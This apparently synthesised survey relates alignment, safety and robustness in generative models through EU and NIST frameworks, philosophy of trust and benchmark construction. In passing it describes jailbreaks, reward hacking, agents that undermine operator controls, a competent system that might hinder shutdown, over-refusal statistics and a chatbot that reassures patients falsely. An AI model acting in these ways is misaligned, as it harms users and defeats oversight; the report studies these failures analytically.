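# Trustworthy generative models: alignment, safety and robustness as one research agenda

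## Generative models and the three properties asked of them

A generative model is a machine-learning model that learns the distribution of its training data and produces new text, images, audio or video from it. ChatGPT runs on one, as does any program that turns captions into pictures. Since about 2023, researchers and public funders have grouped much of their work on these models under the term "trustworthiness", meaning the properties that would justify relying on a model. Lists of those properties differ, but most include safety and robustness, and alignment is usually included or closely associated. The three properties are distinct, though telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the models work.

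### What a generative model does

A probability distribution assigns every possible outcome a number for how likely it is. For a language model the outcomes are pieces of text. The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for any stretch of text it computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the probability of a whole answer as a product:

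$$f_\theta(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} f_\theta(y_t \mid y_{t-1},\dots,y_1,x)$$

Here $x$ is the user's prompt, $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the answer in order, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a patient asks how to take a tablet. If "with" has a probability of 0.5 as the first word, and "food" then has a probability of 0.6 as the next, the probability that the answer begins "with food" is $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. To write the answer, the program draws a first token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities and draws again. A patient who asks twice may therefore get two different answers. The probabilities reflect which text is likely given the training data, so a probable answer can still be false.

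Most image generators are diffusion models. In training, developers add random noise to captioned pictures and teach a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by a caption. The result for "a doctor with a patient" is one sample from a distribution over all the pictures that would fit. If nearly all the doctors in the training pictures were men, nearly all the doctors in the new ones will be too.

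A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Not all foundation models are generative. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of BERT, an older language model that mainly classifies text. A small network that can only draw faces is generative but isn't a foundation model. Nearly all the research on trustworthiness concerns models that are both.

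### How developers make a language model

A model that has only learned to continue web text may well answer a patient's question with another question, since web pages often list several in a row. Getting from there to a usable chatbot takes further stages, which *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) sets out in roughly this order, apart from the filters at the end:

1. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This stage gives the model most of its knowledge and ability, along with whatever errors and prejudices the text contains.
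2. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, typically instructions paired with good answers. This can change the model's habits and its command of a subject, for better or worse.
3. In preference training, they push it towards answers that people, or a reward model standing in for people, prefer. This changes which of its possible answers the model tends to give, including whether it refuses; reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form.
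4. At deployment, they add filters, separate programs that check the prompt or the answer. A filter changes what reaches the user and leaves the model as it was.

The roles of training and alignment are less distinct than they appear in the list. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, treats training as the source of a model's knowledge and ability, and alignment as the steering of them. It leaves open whether preference training ever adds new reasoning ability or only draws out what the model gained in pretraining. Steering can also begin during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding synthetic documents to the pretraining data improved the model's later alignment and complemented the effect of post-training.

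The risk of damage is easiest to see in fine-tuning. *On the Challenges and Opportunities in Generative AI* (Manduchi, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) warned that standard methods overemphasise the new task and can make a model less robust in general. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) found both gains and losses when it compared small general models with related models adapted for medicine. On one set of exam questions, a medical version of Qwen 3 scored 72% and the general version 56%. On another, a medical Llama scored 59% and a general Llama of the same size 80%, possibly because the medical training had overwritten older skills.

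No stage is reliable enough on its own, so developers now combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards to limit the damage when one fails. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes this strategy as defence in depth. Image models also need layered safeguards. Huang and colleagues note that users found ways past the safety filters of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's 2023 image generator.

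### Alignment, safety, robustness

Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers or users intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) quotes a common definition that refers to an AI's goals, values and behaviours, but notes that scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. In practice, much research aims only at "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". In this sense, a chatbot "pursues" a goal if its answers consistently serve that goal.

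Safety means avoiding harm from a model, whether through accident, misuse or the model's own conduct. Researchers dispute this broad definition. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend it in *What Is AI Safety?*, where they count any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as part of the field, including work on bias and privacy. They also document that safety researchers tend to reserve the term for catastrophes that future systems might cause. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to settings without an adversary and leaves deliberate attacks to security. The broad definition is more practical for a public chatbot, because curious and malicious users share the same interface.

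Robustness is the degree to which good behaviour persists when inputs, users or surroundings change, whether by chance or through an adversary's actions. Chance changes usually involve distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. For example, a chatbot trained on doctors' notes may have to respond to patients who describe their symptoms in their own words. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls systems robust when they "continue to behave as intended under a broad range of circumstances". Testers must therefore establish what behaviour was intended before they can measure robustness.

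### One medical chatbot, three versions

Imagine a hospital that runs a chatbot for its patients and wants it to give accurate advice.

A medical chatbot trained on patients' ratings may learn to reassure, because patients rate good news highly. A man with chest pain can describe it in medical terms, slang or broken English, and the chatbot will answer each time that it is probably nothing. This chatbot is very robust to changes in wording, but it is misaligned. Its robustness makes the misalignment more harmful, since rephrasing the question never produces a correct answer.

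In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) distinguished two ways that a system which acquires its own objective during training can fail in a new situation. It may break down, or it may competently pursue an objective that its developers never wanted. Mikulik thought the competent failure more dangerous in general, because a capable system might, for example, hinder attempts to shut it down. In the discussion beneath the post, readers doubted that behaviour divides so neatly. For example, a classifier that fails on a picture of a panda may have lost an ability, or it may never have had the objective of recognising pandas. One reply was that people can often make a good guess by experimenting with fine-tuning or prompts. Mikulik had already conceded that there was no obvious way to measure the robustness of either abilities or objectives.

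Suppose the developers got the goal right and the chatbot gives accurate advice until a patient rewords the question. This failure is well documented. Alkaeed and colleagues had a language model reword each of 200 multiple-choice medical questions ten times. Automatic checks and a clinician then removed the versions that had changed the meaning, leaving 1,761. Across 16 open models, a rewording changed the answer 7 to 17% of the time on average. For 15 to 37% of the questions, depending on the model and the question set, at least one rewording turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. Translating clinical terms into everyday language, which patients are likely to use, was among the most disruptive changes. However, these were small models, and the main test used compressed versions of them. Compression made several of the models less stable.

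Larger models have the same problem. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same abstracts of clinical trials and asked either whether a treatment works or whether it does not work. The two answers agreed on the direction of the evidence 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when the positive question was asked twice. The framing therefore lowered agreement by about four percentage points, a real effect but much smaller than the disagreement between answers to the same question. In longer conversations, where the simulated patient kept pressing a view, the gap grew to nearly eight points. For models that read medical images, *PSF-Med* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini changed its answer 19.3% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 22.8%. These rates come from the 500 questions where models had changed their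 answers most, so the rates for ordinary questions would presumably be lower.

The last version of the chatbot responds correctly however a request is worded, and does what its user wants. A user who wants to keep an elderly relative drowsy until he has signed a new will asks which of the man's medicines would do it, and the chatbot explains clearly and correctly. It is robust and, as far as the user is concerned, aligned, but it is not safe.

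*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) makes the general form of this argument about hypothetical future AI that surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual work. People can't deliberately misuse a system that doesn't do what they want, so successful alignment helps make misuse possible. The paper suggests that current systems may face a milder form of the same tradeoff. The hospital never intended its chatbot to help with the will, so the chatbot is misaligned with the hospital's intentions, and whether a system counts as aligned depends on whose intentions are considered. But alignment and safety are still different properties. If a hospital wanted to steer patients towards its most expensive treatments, it could have a chatbot that is perfectly aligned with its developers and still harms patients.

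People are harmed in each version, which suggests that safety is a different sort of property from alignment and robustness. Safety describes an outcome, and a failure of either of the other two can make a system unsafe. A system can also be safe without being aligned. A chatbot that answered every question with "see a doctor" would be fairly safe and extremely robust, but it would not do what a hospital wants.

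### Why classifiers were easier

Much of the theory of robustness grew up around classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed list of labels. Take one that reads a chest X-ray and outputs "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Schwinn and colleagues define its robustness at an input $x$ by the worst change in output that an allowed change of input can cause:

$$\delta^*(x)=\max_{\tilde{x}\in\mathcal{C}(x)} d_{\text{out}}\big(f(x),f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

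$\mathcal{C}(x)$ is the set of allowed changes, for instance all X-rays in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount. The distance $d_{\text{out}}$ is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. Computing $\delta^*$ exactly is usually infeasible, but researchers can bound it from below and above. A successful attack gives a lower bound, since the worst case is at least as bad as that attack. Certification, a mathematical guarantee that the output stays within some limit for every input in a stated set, gives an upper bound.

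Each part of the formula is hard to apply to a chatbot. The outputs are open-ended, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different answers of 100 tokens. The distance is hard to measure because no formula reliably captures difference in meaning. Alkaeed and colleagues point out that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can score as highly similar on the standard measures. It is also unclear which changes to the input to allow, since a rewording can be any length.

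Generative tasks also lack a single correct answer. Whether an X-ray shows pneumonia has one right answer, at least in principle, but there are many good answers to a question about whether to have an operation, and many good pictures of "a doctor with a patient". Developers have to work out what they intended from people's preferences, and people disagree, including about what is harmful. Schwinn and colleagues describe a grey area between a plain refusal, a willing but useless reply and a harmful one, where raters may disagree on whether an attack worked. They also mention tests that count copying copyrighted text as a robustness failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. A low score on such a test may reflect a design choice.

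A generative model can also serve many uses, whereas the X-ray classifier has one job in one department. The model behind the hospital's chatbot may also help novelists, programmers and teenagers, and a sentence about fatal doses that is appropriate for a nurse may be inappropriate for someone else. Huang and colleagues argue that testers must therefore check the model's behaviour across many tasks and contexts, and keep checking because developers continue to update it.

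The medical studies dealt with open-ended answers by in effect turning generative models back into classifiers. Alkaeed and colleagues allowed their models only the letters A to E, and Yun and colleagues had another model reduce each answer to one of four verdicts. This is a sensible way to get a score, but it leaves out everything else the patient would have read.

### Three research problems or one?

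The imaginary chatbots suggest that three separate properties are needed, because each chatbot fails in its own way and fixing one failure would do little for the others. Better ratings won't stop a chatbot from failing on slang, for example, and practice with slang won't stop it from helping with the will.

Failures in real models are harder to assign to a single property. A jailbreak, for example, is a prompt that gets harmful text out of a model whose developers trained it to refuse. It involves alignment because the model departs from what its developers intended, robustness because an adversary caused the departure, and safety because somebody may get hurt. Schwinn and colleagues call alignment and robustness "inherently entangled" in such cases, and they recommend dividing the problem into parts small enough to measure.

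There is also some evidence that work on one property affects the others. In *Aligned but Fragile* (2026), the safety training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, held up under standard conditions but weakened after slight changes to the model's weights, such as storing them at lower precision. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) trained models in two ways on the same 251,334 moral annotations. Standard alignment training taught the intended judgements but left the models more vulnerable to adversarial prompts. Training that reorganised how the models represent moral categories improved the judgements less but made the models harder to attack. If results like these are typical, a laboratory that works on alignment alone can lose robustness without noticing.

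Whether alignment, safety and robustness are three research problems or one matters for funding as well as for theory. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that the boundaries of a field affect who works with whom and whom the public listens to as experts, even more so once funding bodies adopt those boundaries. A funder can reasonably pay for work on one of the three and leave the rest to others only if they are separate problems.

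## How trustworthiness became a list of properties

Governments and standards bodies have mostly avoided deciding whether alignment, safety and robustness are one research problem or three. They put safety and robustness on a list with several other properties and call the whole list trustworthiness.

The habit of defining trustworthiness as a list of properties is older than generative models. *Trustworthy AI* (2021), an article in *Communications of the ACM* by the Columbia University computer scientist Jeannette Wing, traces its history. In 1999 the US National Academies published a report called *Trust in Cyberspace*, and in 2002 Bill Gates sent Microsoft's staff a memo on "trustworthy computing". The US National Science Foundation funded a series of research programmes with "trust" or "trustworthy" in their names. According to Wing, trustworthy computing came to mean reliability, safety,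 security, privacy, availability and usability.

Programmers write the behaviour of a payroll system line by line, whereas a machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data. Wing therefore added accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability and ethical conduct, and left room for more. She was writing for other researchers, whom she wanted to extend formal verification to AI. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property. For an ordinary program, engineers try to prove $M \models P$, which reads "program $M$ has property $P$". For a learned model, Wing wrote

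$$D, M \models P$$

because the claim also depends on the data $D$, including data that nobody has seen yet. Somebody must therefore state in advance what the unseen data will be like. A hospital might prove that its chatbot answers consistently when patients write as they did in last year's records. It would have proved nothing about a patient who writes in slang.

### The official lists

The European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018 (Digital Watch, *EU High-Level Expert Group presents ethics guidelines for AI*). The group published draft guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text in April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) states that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, with robustness covering the social environment as well as the technology.

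The group then turned these broad aims into seven requirements. Altiorem's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, a library summary, lists them as human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and the handling of data, transparency, fair treatment without discrimination, the wellbeing of society and the environment, and accountability. Robustness and safety are therefore combined in one requirement. The guidelines end with an assessment list mainly for developers and deployers, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. A company could work through the list before releasing a product but was not required to.

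The American list came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes technical standards. Congress had asked for it in a 2020 law. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. More than 240 organisations contributed to it over 18 months, according to NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

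The framework's chapter on the subject, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

Of the seven characteristics, NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for the rest, and relates accountability and transparency to all the others. Robustness is a component of "valid and reliable", and NIST defines it as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Deliberate attacks mostly belong to "secure and resilient", so NIST divides robustness, as this report uses the term, between two headings. NIST's definition of robustness also includes some safety, since a robust system should minimise harm to people when it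 operates in an unexpected setting. Safety itself concerns danger to life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". An insulting answer would not normally be unsafe in this sense, though many later benchmarks would count it as unsafe.

NIST's list of properties does not include alignment, although NIST does write about systems "performing as intended". NIST released the framework in January 2023, about eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and had drafted most of it with other kinds of AI in mind. In July 2024 it added a generative AI profile, a companion document organised by risk, to help organisations find the risks peculiar to generative models and choose actions against them. The unofficial summary *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* lists twelve risks, none of them named alignment or robustness. They include confabulation (confident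 false statements), information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, harmful bias, information security and intellectual property.

By 2025 there were enough lists that Huang and colleagues tried to merge them, complaining that companies and governments defined trustworthiness in inconsistent and sometimes conflicting ways. Their team, which included specialists in medicine, law, robotics and computer security, reviewed company policies and texts such as the EU's AI Act. A panel of experts and stakeholders then voted on and ranked the draft guidelines. The eight that remained cover fairness and respect for basic moral principles, transparency about a model's uses and limits, human oversight, developer accountability, robustness, harmlessness balanced against helpfulness, accuracy with honesty about uncertainty, and privacy.

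Huang and colleagues meant these guidelines as a common reference for developers, regulators and researchers, each of whom would choose suitable measures and thresholds. They also built a test suite on the guidelines, TrustGen, which covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics and advanced AI risk. The paper matches some guidelines to accountability and transparency, but TrustGen understandably doesn't test these, since prompting a chatbot can't reveal who will compensate an injured patient. TrustGen's scores therefore measure only the model, although the guidelines also cover the developer.

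### Revisions since 2025

At the end of August 2026, NIST was still revising its framework. NIST notes that the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 required it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's *AI RMF Playbook*, which lists suggested actions for carrying out the framework, was due to be updated after the revision.

None of the seven characteristics has a banned subject in its name. "Fair, with harmful bias managed" seems most at risk of removal, because NIST's explanation of it refers to equality and equity. In the generative AI profile, the entries on information integrity and environmental impacts are closest to the other two subjects. If any of these are removed, the official meaning of trustworthiness will change without any new finding about the models.

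NIST was still using the word "trustworthy" in April 2026, when it published a concept note for a further profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. However, ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a more recent executive order has US agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The European Commission still offers the April 2019 version of its guidelines, but European law has since changed. The preamble to the AI Act of 2024 describes the seven requirements as non-binding principles, but the Act's articles make several of them, including human oversight, accuracy and robustness, mandatory for high-risk systems.

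### An agenda built around accidents

Machine-learning safety researchers assembled a different list. Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) to persuade other machine-learning researchers that accidents were a practical subject. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour resulting from poor design.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated its five problems with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter (side effects), or cover a mess so that it no longer sees one (reward hacking). Its owners may be unable to check every job (scalable oversight). It might try something dangerous while learning (safe exploration), or learn habits in an office that would be hazardous in a factory (distribution shift). Side effects and reward hacking are now standard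 examples of misalignment, and distribution shift is a robustness problem. The paper listed all five together because each can make a robot do damage that nobody wanted. It mentioned privacy, fairness and security as separate concerns.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) added deliberate attacks to the list of concerns. It covers four areas: robustness, or withstanding hazards, including both rare extreme events and deliberate attacks; monitoring, or detecting hazards; alignment, or steering models towards human values that are hard to specify; and systemic safety, or reducing hazards in the wider setting where people deploy the models.

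Neither paper used trust to organise its subject, and the difference has much to do with the intended readers. A hospital manager deciding whether to buy a chatbot wants to know about privacy and liability. A researcher wants to know which technical problems are unsolved, and liability isn't one of them. The manager's list can omit alignment if its other entries already describe everything the manager intends, but the researcher's list has to include it because getting a model to adopt a complicated intention is an unsolved problem.

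### When one term contains another

In 2023 two surveys combined the vocabularies in different ways. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2023), mostly at ByteDance, wrote *Trustworthy LLMs* as a guide to checking whether a language model is aligned, although its categories are close to a NIST list. The seven categories are reliability, safety, fairness, resistance to misuse, explainability and reasoning, adherence to social norms, and robustness. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a survey led from Peking University, gave alignment four aims: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality.

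| Scheme | Alignment | Safety | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues (2016) | No heading of its own; side effects and reward hacking cover much of it | The whole agenda, limited to accidents | One of five problems, as distribution shift |
| European Commission (2019) | Not listed; human agency and oversight comes nearest | Shares one of seven requirements with robustness | Shares that requirement; "robust" is also one of three overall aims |
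| Wing (2021) | Not listed; ethical conduct comes nearest | Inherited from trustworthy computing | Added for AI |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) | One of four problems | The whole agenda | One of four problems, including attacks |
| NIST (2023) | Not listed | One of seven characteristics | Part of "valid and reliable"; attacks go under "secure and resilient" |
| NIST, generative AI profile (2024) | Not listed | Spread over several risks | Not listed; attacks go under information security |
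| Liu and colleagues (2023) | The whole scheme | One of seven categories | One of seven categories |
| Ji and colleagues (2023) | The whole scheme | Not one of the four aims | One of four aims |
| Huang and colleagues (2025) | No dimension of its own; machine ethics and advanced AI risk cover parts | One of seven tested dimensions | One of seven tested dimensions |

These schemes differ largely in how they classify failures, but the classification affects who has to deal with them. A hospital chatbot that changes its advice when a patient switches to slang does the same harm under any heading. Ji and colleagues' scheme treats the failure as a defect of alignment, so the people who train the model would be expected to fix it. NIST's scheme treats it as a defect of validity and reliability, which NIST wants organisations to check by continued testing or monitoring of deployed systems, so some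 of the work falls on the hospital. The EU's scheme puts it under the same requirement as safety, so a company could fill that part of its assessment with evidence about emergency shutdown procedures and say little about slang.

Even a single paper can classify jailbreaks in two ways. The robustness guideline of Huang and colleagues gives jailbreaks as an example of the attacks a model must withstand, but their test suite puts jailbreaks under safety and tests robustness with programmed changes, such as noise added to text or images. A model could therefore earn a high robustness score while failing part of the robustness guideline. Comparing "robustness" across two benchmarks requires first checking where each puts the attacks.

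When one term contains another, a claim relating them can also be true by definition. Liu and colleagues reported that models with more alignment tended to be more trustworthy overall, though the benefit varied between categories. This is informative if "alignment" means a kind of training, because the result could have been different. Liu and colleagues used the word in that sense, but they also used it to mean doing well in the seven categories, and models that are aligned in this second sense do well in them by definition.

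A list of properties also gives no guidance on what to do when two of them conflict. NIST concedes this, giving the example of privacy techniques that reduce accuracy when data are sparse, and remarks that analysis can show how large such a tradeoff is but not how to settle it. It also calls trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Taken literally, this rules out averaging safety and privacy results, because a good privacy result could then make up for a bad safety result.

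### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers think "trustworthiness" was the wrong word from the start, because they distinguish trust from reliance. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) illustrates the difference with Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who told the time by his regular habits. If Kant had slept in, they might have been disappointed but not betrayed, because he had never agreed to keep time for them.

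Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) applied the distinction to machines, using three accounts of trust. On the affective account, I trust you because I expect you to be moved by goodwill towards me. On the normative account, I trust you because I think you ought to do the thing and can be held responsible if you don't. AI has no goodwill and can't be held responsible, so Ryan concluded that it can't be trusted in either sense. On the rational account, I trust you if I have good grounds to predict what you will do. AI can meet this standard, but so can an object such as a bridge, and Ryan thought the standard described reliance rather than trust. He also worried that people who talk of trusting an AI system may stop asking about the people who built it and the people who chose to use it.

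The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger was a member of the EU's expert group. On the day the group presented its guidelines, he published *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019) in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", since only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and described it as a story industry had invented for its customers. He also reported that he and a colleague had drafted "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens, but other members had the phrase removed.

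These complaints are independent. Metzinger's point about the red lines would have been just as strong if the group had avoided the word "trustworthy" and called its document *Ethics guidelines for reliable AI*.

The expert group had anticipated the conceptual objection. In its glossary, the group admits that people don't usually ascribe trust to machines, and extends the word to everyone involved in building and running a system. So "trustworthy AI" would be shorthand, much as a "trustworthy newspaper" refers to editors and reporters. This answers Metzinger's objection about the meaning of the word. The answer works less well for benchmarks because, as TrustGen shows, researchers tend to drop the entries about people once they start scoring models. Ryan's worry about responsibility seems strongest to me here.

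Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp (2023) made a bolder reply in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*. They argued that a thing can have obligations that come from its function, as a heart ought to pump blood, and that an AI system is trustworthy if it meets them, even without goodwill. Their account also explains why the official lists contain what they do, because safety or explainability will often be part of doing a particular job properly. But it is hard to say what an AI system's job is. A general-purpose chatbot has no obvious single function, and if the developer alone decides the function, a chatbot built to steer patients towards expensive treatments meets its obligations by doing so.

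It may help to separate trustability, whether something is the kind of thing anyone can trust, from trustworthiness, whether it deserves that trust. On this distinction, Ryan and Metzinger deny that machines are trustable, while NIST's list describes what a machine must be like to deserve people's confidence. A critic can answer that nothing deserves trust unless someone can trust it. A defender of the lists then has to say that "trustworthy" only means "worth relying on", which concedes Ryan's conceptual point but leaves every item on the lists unchanged. Ori Freiman (2023), in *Making sense of the conceptual nonsense 'trustworthy AI'*, accepted much of the criticism but expected, correctly so far, that the term would stay in use.

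### Does safety belong to the model or to its use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to including safety on the lists. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argued that whether an output is safe depends mostly on context that the model doesn't have. Their main example was phishing emails, which criminals use to trick people into opening harmful links or attachments. The text of such an email can be identical to an honest company's marketing. A model that refused to write anything a criminal could use would be useless to the company, so Narayanan and Kapoor recommended putting most defences elsewhere, such as in email filters.

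One of the TrustGen guidelines is a good test of the argument. To show how a model should balance helpfulness against harm, Huang and colleagues borrow two requests from OpenAI's published rules for its models. One person asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting. Another, who runs a small shop, asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The model should help only the shopkeeper. But a thief can claim to own a shop, and the model can't check. Refusing the first request has some value because it stops careless thieves, but a thief who lies still gets the list of methods, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right about cases like this.

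They are less convincing about models that act on their own. In 2026 NIST and two other US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. As ExecutiveGov describes them, the practices deal with AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) that take uninstructed actions which undermine the operator's controls. Such an incident can happen before the model has customers and without a criminal being involved. The model's surroundings still matter a great deal, and the practices include watching for unexpected activity and confirming containment before agents resume work. But if two models run the same task behind the same controls and only one tries to get round them, the difference is in the models.

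The disagreement becomes clearer with a little notation. Let $h(m,c)$ be the expected harm from model $m$ in context $c$, where the context includes the user, the tools and whatever checks surround the model. Everyone should accept that $h$ depends on $c$; NIST does so when it defines safety "under defined conditions". To say that safety is not a property of models at all, one needs something stronger, namely that models can't be ranked without first fixing the context. They can be if

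$$h(m_1,c) \le h(m_2,c) \quad \text{for every realistic } c,$$

with a strict difference in at least some contexts. It would then be reasonable to call $m_1$ the safer model.

The condition often fails for refusals. A model that won't discuss fatal doses may protect a teenager in distress but endanger the patient of a nurse who needs the figure quickly, so whether it is safer than a model that answers depends on who is asking. The harmlessness guideline of Huang and colleagues rules out content that could cause harm "under any reasonable circumstances", and a model that obeyed it strictly would have to refuse the nurse. The condition is much easier to meet for agents that evade their operators' controls, since it is hard to think of many ordinary settings in which people would be better off with the evasive agent. A safety score can therefore describe a model fairly well when it measures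 evasion, but when it measures refusals, it also needs a description of the users.

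## How a trustworthiness score is made

To score a model on safety, robustness or anything else on these lists, researchers have to decide what to ask it, what counts as a good answer and how to combine the results. Two teams can both make sensible choices and still rank the same models differently.

### From a definition to a number

TrustGen, the test suite of Huang and colleagues, scores image generators on truthfulness, which for these models means drawing what the user asked for. Producing the score takes five steps:

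1. A program samples objects, attributes and relations from a large vocabulary, roughly as often as each occurs in the real world, and checks that it hasn't used the same ones too often.
2. It arranges them with a template, and a language model rewrites the result as a sentence that a user might type.
3. The image generator makes a picture from the sentence.
4. A vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, answers a yes-or-no question about each element that the picture should contain.
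5. The program counts each yes as 1 and each no as 0, averages the answers for each picture, and then averages over all the pictures.

Suppose the sentence is "an elderly doctor in a green coat stands to the left of a patient", and the four questions concern the doctor, his age, his coat and his position. A picture with only his position wrong gets three yeses out of four, or 75 out of 100. The real scores were much lower, ranging from 44.8 for DALL-E 3 to 28.1 for Kolors, a model from the Chinese company Kwai. People who examined the pictures noticed that the generators often placed objects in a scene without relating them to one another.

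A generator that faithfully drew an invented news event would do well on this test, so "truthfulness" here is closer to obeying the prompt. TrustGen uses the same heading for something else in language models. The project's website, *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundational Models*, defines truthfulness in terms of accurate and unbiased information, and the tests check for invented facts, dishonesty and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). GPT-4o's score of 64.0 on these tests doesn't show that it is more truthful than DALL-E 3, because the two models took different tests.

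The judging step adds errors of its own. A program can check an answer against a key if the question has a fixed answer. Open-ended answers need a human judge or, more cheaply, another model. Let $s$ be the true share of good answers, $a$ the chance that the judge passes a bad answer, and $b$ the chance that it fails a good one. The score that researchers see is

$$s_{\text{seen}} = s(1-b) + (1-s)a.$$

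If the judge wrongly fails 10% of good answers and wrongly passes 10% of bad ones, a model with a true score of 90 gets 82 and a model with a true score of 60 gets 58. The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 24. The ranking could change if the judge errs more often in favour of some models, for instance those whose writing resembles its own. To limit this bias, Huang and colleagues take the correct answers from existing data and use language models mainly to phrase the questions.

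### From fixed questions to renewed ones

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early suite of this kind, compared two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its eight categories were toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, machine ethics, fairness and three kinds of robustness. GPT-4 usually did better on standard tests but was easier to mislead with jailbreaking prompts, possibly because it followed the misleading instructions more precisely.

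The TrustLLM benchmark (2024) tested 16 language models on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics, using more than 30 datasets. Proprietary models generally beat open ones, whose weights anyone can download, though a few open models came close. Some models refused harmless prompts too often, and the smallest Llama 2 model refused 57% of one such set. Yue Huang led the teams behind both TrustLLM and TrustGen, and a public grant has since paid for TrustLLM's continuation. The benchmark is unrelated to the Horizon Europe project of the same name.

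Both suites asked fixed questions, which soon go out of date and which later models may have memorised. TrustGen has three modules for making new ones. The metadata curator gathers raw material from existing datasets, the web or a generative model. The test case builder turns this material into questions. For example, a note that spitting in public is uncivilised might become "Is spitting in public considered good behavior?", with "no" as the correct answer. The contextual variator then rewords the question, changes its length or changes its format, say from multiple choice to free text, because models can be sensitive to all three. Finally, people check that the question has kept its meaning and is good enough to use.

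Renewing a test's questions makes memorised answers less useful, but it also makes scores from different dates harder to compare, because the models may have faced different questions. Researchers can solve this by retesting the earlier model on the new questions, as long as its developer still offers it.

The conference version of *TrustGen* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers 39 models, which the Hoover Institution divides into 8 text-to-image models, 21 language models and 10 vision-language models. The longer 2025 paper has tables for 37 models, including 19 language models. Readers can use these tables to examine more closely the claim that open models now rival proprietary ones.

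The claim holds up well among language models. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, averaged 82.4, just behind GPT-4o with 82.6. However, 16 of the 19 language models have the same score for fairness as for privacy, to two decimal places. This looks like a copying error, and the averages include it. Without those two columns, Llama and GPT-4o both average 83.6 across the other five.

It holds up less well among vision-language models, where the best open model, Llama 3.2 11B, averaged 64.9 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 75.5. Six of the seven proprietary models beat all three open ones. Huang and colleagues also found that the gap between leading models had generally narrowed to less than ten points. This fits the language models (averages of 74.9 to 82.8) much better than the vision-language models (47.3 to 75.5).

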